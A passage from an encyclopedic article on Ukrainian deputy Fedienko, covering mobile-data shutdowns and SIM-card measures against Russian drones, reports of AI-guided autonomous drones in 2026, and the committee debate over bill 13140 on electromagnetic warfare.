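### The critics, and what Ukraine did

Critics of the shutdowns pointed out that Shaheds do not rely mainly on mobile networks to navigate and often fly where there is no coverage. Ivan Stupak, a military analyst and former SBU officer, thought that cutting data sector by sector would be only partly effective because the drones could switch to other guidance systems. In prm.ua's *Disabling mobile internet during "shaheed" attacks* (2025), he estimated that there were about five of these, but said he was not a technical expert. Cutting data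 would also make it harder for civilians to get air-raid warnings during attacks, since many Ukrainians follow them on their phones.

Russia has tried the cruder approach of shutting down mobile internet. Novaya Gazeta Europe acknowledged in *Going dark* (2025) that a shutdown can knock a drone off course and disrupt its video, but the pattern of shutdowns was hard to explain because Yakutia, over 5,000 kilometres from the fighting, had more of them than the border region of Belgorod. In November 2025 Russia added a "cooling" period, which cuts mobile internet for 24 hours on SIM cards returning from abroad. Meduza (2025) judged that this would not stop drones and mostly inconvenienced ordinary users.

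Ukraine chose narrower measures. In September 2025 Andriy Hnatov, chief of the General Staff, said the military did not plan to cut communications but might reduce 4G or 5G capacity locally during attacks (Militarnyi, *Ukraine's General Staff Plans to Restrict Mobile Internet During Russian Attacks*). *If Russians launch drones with SIM cards on a large scale* (Oliynyk, 2025) cited a General Staff source who said parliament was considering a draft law to allow shutdowns during air raids, but there is no public sign that it passed.

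In February 2026 a new Russian tactic reopened the argument. Large winged drones began carrying small FPV drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, and releasing them in areas with good mobile coverage. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Russia's "Mother Drones" Are Forcing New Surveillance Laws in Ukraine*, pilots in Russia then steered them to their targets through Ukraine's 4G (LTE) network. Beskrestnov, by now an adviser to the defence minister, reversed his position. In dev.ua's *SIM cards in passports and internet shutdowns during alarms*, he called for requiring a passport to buy SIM cards, limiting the number per person so that one buyer could no longer send 3,000 to Russia, and cutting mobile data during alerts. Fedienko's warning about drones receiving commands over mobile networks had come true, but for a different kind of drone and with a human pilot.

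Parliament still hasn't made it compulsory to register SIM cards with a passport. In November 2026 the telecoms analyst Oleksandr Hlushchenko thought this was unlikely to happen soon, because supporters would first have to show that registration helps against drones (InternetUA, *Частина SIM-карт в Україні може перестати працювати*, 2026). Courts have meanwhile punished suppliers. One sentenced a 22-year-old man to 12 years for sending 500 Kyivstar cards to a Russian military drone centre (InternetUA, *На Черкащині винесли вирок молодику, який замовив 500 українських SIM-карт*, 2026).

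The technical blocking seems to have worked against Shaheds. Beskrestnov said in April 2026 that each one carried a SIM card from the Russian operator Tele2 and that Ukraine had blocked roaming for these cards, according to Ukrinform's *Russian Shahed drones equipped with SIM cards whose roaming blocked in Ukraine*. On 28 November, the Russian outlet Lenta.ru (2026) nevertheless quoted Viktor Hleba, a supplier of LTE equipment, repeating the old claim that Russian drones used Kyivstar's masts as landmarks and its network to transmit data.

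A few days later, Beskrestnov called reports of control through Kyivstar nonsense. According to TSN's *Чи справді Росія керує дронами через український мобільний зв'язок* (2026), he said that hundreds of monitoring posts had detected no working LTE modems on Shaheds in flight and that Ukrainian networks refused the modems when they tried to register. Russia had turned to its own mesh network, in which drones relay signals to one another. The drones could still send telemetry through Russian and Belarusian networks within 20 to 30 kilometres of the border. As an official, he has an interest in reassuring people, but he had also raised the alarm in February when he saw LTE in use. His denial responds to Hleba's point about data but does not settle the point about landmarks, because a drone that only receives signals from masts leaves no trace in an operator's logs.

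### AI guidance in 2026

Shutting down a network does not stop a drone that needs no link. With AI guidance, software compares the camera's picture with stored images of the terrain to work out where the drone is. Near the target, a program trained on many pictures picks out a vehicle or a building, follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. Jamming satellite navigation or the pilot's signal does not interrupt this, so defenders have to hide the target, deceive the camera or shoot the drone down.

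In June 2025, Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy such drones. Beskrestnov's denial that Shaheds used AI dates from the same period and may soon have become outdated, since by 19 June prm.ua was already advertising a report on a new Shahed with a camera and AI. A year later Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said that Russian drones used AI to navigate and lock on to targets, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026).

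Stronger evidence came from an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A drone heading for a petrol station failed to get round an apartment block and hit a wall where people were sheltering, killing three of them, according to the New York Times report summarised in Gordon's *Роботи-вбивці літатимуть у небі* (2026). LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone, a cheap winged type called Molniya, had chosen its target by itself. That month, Beskrestnov reported that Russia was using autonomous Molniya and V2U drones on a large scale.

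Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), published two weeks after the attack, nevertheless said that every drone still needed a human operator and used only elements of machine vision. If the wreckage analysis is right, that was already out of date on how targets are chosen, although people still launch the drone and decide where to send it. By September, the news agency УНН said more cautiously in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

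Yuriy Cherevashenko, deputy commander of Ukraine's Air Force, believes that Russia also uses AI to plan attacks. In DSnews (2026), he cited a series of long raids on Odesa that came in waves with very short pauses, which he thought would be extremely difficult to organise without AI. This is weaker evidence than wreckage, because good staff work and ordinary planning software might produce the same pattern.

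Ukraine also has AI-guided weapons, including automated gun turrets used by its Air Force. According to the Khartiia brigade, Bumblebee drones can pick out a target, lock on to it and finish the attack with or without a pilot, even under jamming. The drones are made by Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Gordon found no mass use of fully autonomous drones on the Ukrainian side as of August 2026. The reason was that manufacturers considered the risks too high, and one of them asked who would be responsible if a child died.

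Fedienko has no known public statement on autonomous weapons or on how much control a person should keep over them. The closest he came was passing on The Economist's report in May 2025, but his own comments were about SIM cards and antennas. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has called autonomous drones a "plague of the third millennium", according to 24 Kanal (2026).

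## The electronic warfare bill and drone supply, 2025 to 2026

Fedienko's main legislative proposal on drones concerns the jammers, lasers and sensors that defenders use against them. On 28 March 2025 he and other deputies registered bill 13140, which would have the armed forces defend "electromagnetic space" as they defend the country's airspace. Most of the state bodies that deal with radio commented on the bill. Nearly all of them wanted to change its wording, though few opposed its aim.

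### What the bill would change

The Verkhovna Rada's text of the bill defines electromagnetic space as the part of outer space, air, land, water and cyberspace where electromagnetic waves "propagate without an artificial waveguide". A waveguide is anything that channels waves, such as a copper line or an optical fibre, so the definition covers freely travelling radio waves, infrared, visible light and X-rays, but not signals in a cable. It would also exclude the control links of FPV drones that trail an optical fibre back to the pilot, which both armies fly because nobody can jam them.

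The same text defines electromagnetic warfare as organisational and technical measures to deter or repel armed aggression against Ukraine in electromagnetic space. The term would gradually replace "radio-electronic warfare", the usual Ukrainian name for EW, and cover more. The current law on electronic communications covers radio waves below 3,000 GHz. Petro Yatsuk, an engineer who helped write the bill, told the National Security Committee that it would add frequencies from zero to 8 kHz and from 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10²⁴ Hz. The lower band adds little because the current definition sets no lower limit. The upper band matters more for drones because it includes the frequencies used by thermal imaging and by lasers that can burn a drone or dazzle its camera.

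The bill amends five laws:

| Law | Main changes |
|---|---|
| On the Defence of Ukraine | Defines electromagnetic space and warfare; treats a foreign blockade of that space as armed aggression; allows operations there on the President's decision |
| On the Armed Forces | Makes the forces guard electromagnetic space and lets them use weapons to keep it inviolable, even in peacetime |
| On National Security | Adds "electromagnetic security" to state policy; removes the radio spectrum from the tasks of the State Special Communications Service |
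| On Mobilisation | Exempts from call-up certain civil servants who work on electromagnetic warfare |
| On Electronic Communications | Has the General Staff organise electromagnetic warfare; widens wartime limits on equipment; bans unregistered military radio equipment |

The General Staff would gain the most power under the bill. According to the Verkhovna Rada's comparison table, its task would change from "radio-electronic protection" and monitoring to reconnaissance, jamming and protection. It would also organise the use of EW devices in state bodies, military formations and enterprises of any ownership, which could include a jammer on the roof of a private factory. In another article, the bill would delete the phrase that limits the General Staff to radio frequencies allocated for defence.

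The Cabinet of Ministers would set the rules for military use of electromagnetic space. It can already restrict radio equipment under martial law, and the bill would extend this power to any "electromagnetic device", meaning one designed to emit or receive electromagnetic waves. Taken literally, this definition includes a torch, because light is an electromagnetic wave. The drafting of Article 40 is also careless, since the comparison table lists EW devices among the equipment that the state may restrict, but the bill's text omits them.

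Little would change at first for crews that jam drones. They would use the same equipment under the same orders. The bill provides no extra money and does not settle who may jam which frequencies and when. Its sponsors expect the benefits to be mainly legal. Commanders would have firmer grounds for ordering the use of new weapons, and supply officers would have a category under which to order and account for devices such as lasers.

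In its comments on the bill, the Defence Ministry proposed the rule that crews would notice most, a single procedure for using EW equipment across all the defence and security forces. It would cover both centralised and decentralised use and include a record of operating time. The General Staff would have to agree the procedure with the Ministry of Digital Transformation, because jamming affects civilian equipment. The Armed Forces' directorate for electronic and cyber warfare asked for the same thing.

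The ban on unregistered equipment might also affect crews. It would forbid the use of any military radio device whose technology is not in the national frequency plan or whose type is not in the General Staff's register. Drone makers change frequencies to escape jamming, so jammer makers have to adapt. Under a strict reading, a workshop's new jammer would be illegal at the front until its technology and type were listed.

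### Do the armed forces need the bill?

Telas, an association of leading telecom operators, commented that existing rules already let military users employ EW equipment. In its table of objections, dated 15 April 2025, Telas said it could not see what problem the new definitions would solve. It also warned that the ban on unregistered equipment would slow the introduction of new EW and unmanned systems during the war. The Defence Ministry and the EW directorate also wanted to drop the ban.

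In a letter to the committee, Telas also pointed out that Articles 2 and 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which the sponsors had cited, do not mention electromagnetic space. Article 3 commits members to develop their capacity to resist armed attack, which could justify almost any defence bill.

Yatsuk answered that present law covers only radio frequencies, and only protection, so the forces lack legal grounds for systematic jamming. The current wording of the General Staff's task supports him. But the bill's sponsors write in the explanatory note that the Armed Forces have a directorate that plans and conducts operations in the spectrum, including jamming. Telas is therefore right that the forces can jam without the bill, though its members also have an interest in limiting the General Staff's say over frequencies. The better argument for the bill is that a power the forces use every day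 should have a clear basis in law.

Telas found it unclear who would take over the radio spectrum tasks that the bill removes from the State Special Communications Service. The Service accepted the change because the law governing it does not list those tasks. It asked parliament to add "active counteraction to aggression in cyberspace" to its duties.

The Finance Ministry did not object to the bill. In its opinion of 21 April 2025, it accepted the sponsors' statement that the bill would cost nothing, but wanted the Defence Ministry and the General Staff to confirm that they could do the work with their existing staff and budget. Neither the Defence Ministry's representative nor the General Staff's addressed this when the National Security Committee discussed the bill. The sponsors' zero-cost estimate is plausible for changes in terminology, but less so for control of the whole electromagnetic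 spectrum.

On 13 May 2025 Fedienko's former colleagues on the Digital Transformation Committee advised against the proposed changes to the law on electronic communications. They argued that rules for military operations belong in defence law, and that the Cabinet and the General Staff can already regulate military equipment. They also warned that the new terms do not match the European Union's. Ukraine adopted the communications law to align its rules with the EU's, so a mismatch could count against the country when the EU assesses its progress.

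Yatsuk replied that the bill keeps the EU's terms for the radio spectrum and only adds the rest of the electromagnetic spectrum for the military. Fedienko's expert group also wrote that the combined phrase "radio-frequency (electromagnetic) spectrum" was meant for passages about military powers. But the bill also uses it elsewhere, in the article on wartime limits for equipment, whoever owns it, and in a provision on rationed services for the population. Moving the military provisions to defence law would resolve most of the committee's objection while preserving the bill's purpose.

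Several bodies also disliked the bill's use of "space" and "spectrum" as synonyms. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (Мінцифри) said that a spectrum is a range of frequencies, while a space is the environment in which the waves travel. The communications regulator, with which Fedienko later quarrelled, made the same distinction but favoured passing the bill with amendments. The Defence Ministry (Міноборони) also agreed to the bill, subject to its comments. It wanted to define electromagnetic space as a physical environment of interacting fields and emissions that affects operations on land, at sea, in the air, in outer space and in cyberspace. The staff of the National Security and Defence Council had no comments.

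### The research department and the ten-year-old documents

Parliament's research department, which reviews bills before first reading, gave its opinion on 5 September 2025. It doubted that the sponsors had justified separating electromagnetic space from the state's air and water space. It argued that if electromagnetic space is by definition part of the others, the phrase "electromagnetic, air and water space" is redundant. It also questioned how the armed forces could mark out a combat zone in a space without borders, or keep such a space inviolable.

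In his letter to the committee's chairman, Fedienko praised the depth of these comments but dismissed their basis, saying that they rested on documents NATO's leadership had written more than ten years earlier. But the point-by-point commentary he attached shows that the department had cited newer documents from outside NATO, including a 2022 US Defense Department strategy on joint command and a 2021 EU document on military operations in cyberspace.

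His answer could apply at most to another of the department's sources, NATO's terminology database, which defines the electromagnetic spectrum simply as the full range of waves arranged by frequency or wavelength. But the expert group conceded that NATO still understood the spectrum this way and had not finished changing its procedures. The newer documents the group relied on are American. One of them, a 2020 manual of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, calls the spectrum "a maneuver space" and compares operations there with those in the physical domains. That supports giving the spectrum more attention in military planning, but the quoted passage does not call it a separate domain.

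The sponsors have also been inconsistent about the number of domains. The explanatory note lists the electromagnetic spectrum as the seventh, after a list that includes information. The commentary lists it as the sixth, and Fedienko told the committee it was the sixth of seven. An article that Yatsuk co-wrote in 2025, *Електромагнітний простір у сфері оборони* ("Electromagnetic space in defence"), found no single agreed definition of electromagnetic space. The department had good reason to ask for more clarity before parliament wrote a definition into law.

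The commentary answers some of the other criticisms better than the letter. On repetition, the experts say that physical space has four dimensions (latitude, longitude, height or depth, and time), while electromagnetic space adds frequency, power and signal structure. Two transmitters can work in the same place at the same time without interfering if they use different frequencies. This is a sound reason to manage the spectrum separately, but it does not require a new kind of territory.

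The group proposes to measure power flux density at borders, meaning the radio power that arrives on each square metre. States already agree on such limits at their borders. For a transmitter that radiates *P* watts evenly in all directions, the density at distance *d* is *P*/(4π*d*²). One kilowatt gives about 0.8 microwatts per square metre at 10 kilometres and a quarter of that at 20. States could therefore define a violation exactly. The group recalls that the Soviet Union treated excessive interference with its missile-warning radars as aggression.

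The bill contains none of this. It sets no limit and no method of measurement, yet it would let the forces use weapons in peacetime to keep electromagnetic space inviolable. The Defence Ministry and the EW directorate both said that nobody could guarantee the inviolability of a space without clear borders, and they wanted to delete the provision. The bill is supposed to help the forces, but on this point they agreed with the research department.

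The department also thought it unwise for the law to take effect on the day after publication, since the government would need time to change its own rules. The experts replied that "the war does not wait".

### The committee's decision

Fedienko treated the bill as less urgent when the National Security Committee took it up on 5 June 2026. According to the Verkhovna Rada's transcript, he told members it was probably a bill for the future rather than today. Radio waves were only "a drop in the sea", he said, and the rest of the spectrum was in a legal vacuum. He argued that the Constitution requires parliament to legislate the principles for using natural resources, so officials should not settle the matter with departmental rules. He also wanted Ukrainian terms that matched NATO's in substance and everyone from a soldier to a general could understand.

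The General Staff's representative supported a first reading on condition that the sponsors took account of comments the General Staff had sent in April 2025. When Iryna Friz, an opposition deputy, asked what these were, he mentioned the definitions of electromagnetic space and warfare, and permits for importing equipment. Friz also established that the committee on European integration had not given an opinion on the bill, and noted that parliament's rules require one.

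Friz then asked which countries already had such a law. Fedienko named American strategies, and Roman Kostenko, the committee's secretary, objected that parliament was adopting a law, not a government strategy. Yatsuk said that France had legislated but did not name the law, which was a weak answer given how heavily the bill's sponsors rely on foreign practice.

Fedir Venislavskyi supported the bill and wanted it to require tests of whether new weapons can withstand electromagnetic attack. He said the Soviet arms industry had strict standards for this and Ukraine now hardly tested at all. The bill contains nothing on such tests, so he offered to help write the provision before second reading. He also expected a cheap weapon that destroys electronics to change the course of a future war, since it could stop FPV drones and let tanks return to the battlefield.

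All 13 members who voted recommended that parliament adopt the bill as a basis. When Fedienko apologised afterwards for the scientists' terminology, Kostenko told him, "we simply trust you." Friz asked for a separate presentation in case her faction wanted one, and Fedienko promised a version for ordinary people that would still include the pictures from American doctrine. He also promised that a working group would consider every proposal from the ministries, the General Staff and the parties.

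SUD.UA's *Electronic Warfare Units Will Receive New Status and Powers* (2026) reported the recommendation the same day. No public sign of a vote in the chamber has emerged since, so the bill still appears to be waiting for its first reading.

### Drone supply and the dismissal of Fedorov

The military wants to add to bill 13140 the changes that would most help the supply of drones and jammers. The General Staff currently issues import permits for military radio equipment only to the army and other official users. The EW directorate wants companies that import for these users to receive permits too, and customs to process the permits electronically. A manufacturer could then import a transmitter or a jammer component without a military unit acting as the importer. Yatsuk told the committee that the sponsors had not meant the bill to cover procurement and permits, which he thought belonged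 in separate bills.

It is unclear what role, if any, Fedienko had in bill 11144, on powers for the State Special Communications Service to supply drones, or in the tax exemptions for drones. He is also not known to have sponsored bill 13600, which would have introduced strict control and compulsory registration of civilian drones after martial law. Dev.ua's *Deputies fail to vote on bill on deanonymization of drones* reported that bill 13600 failed at first reading with 199 votes, 27 too few. The total does not show how Fedienko voted.

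Fedienko took a public position on who should run the Defence Ministry. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former head of the Ministry of Digital Transformation, lost his post as defence minister in the summer of 2026. On 16 July DSnews reported that Fedorov, by then a former minister, had decided to speak openly about problems in the state and was urging deputies, in crude terms, to show some independence.

Six days later Fedienko told 24 Kanal that he had not supported the dismissal. He said it would be good if Zelensky and Fedorov reached an understanding and Fedorov returned to the ministry, but that little now depended on deputies. Parliament votes on the appointment of a defence minister, but only the President can nominate one. Fedienko was openly disagreeing with the President, whose party he belongs to, although the remark alone does not show which of Fedorov's policies he wanted to keep.
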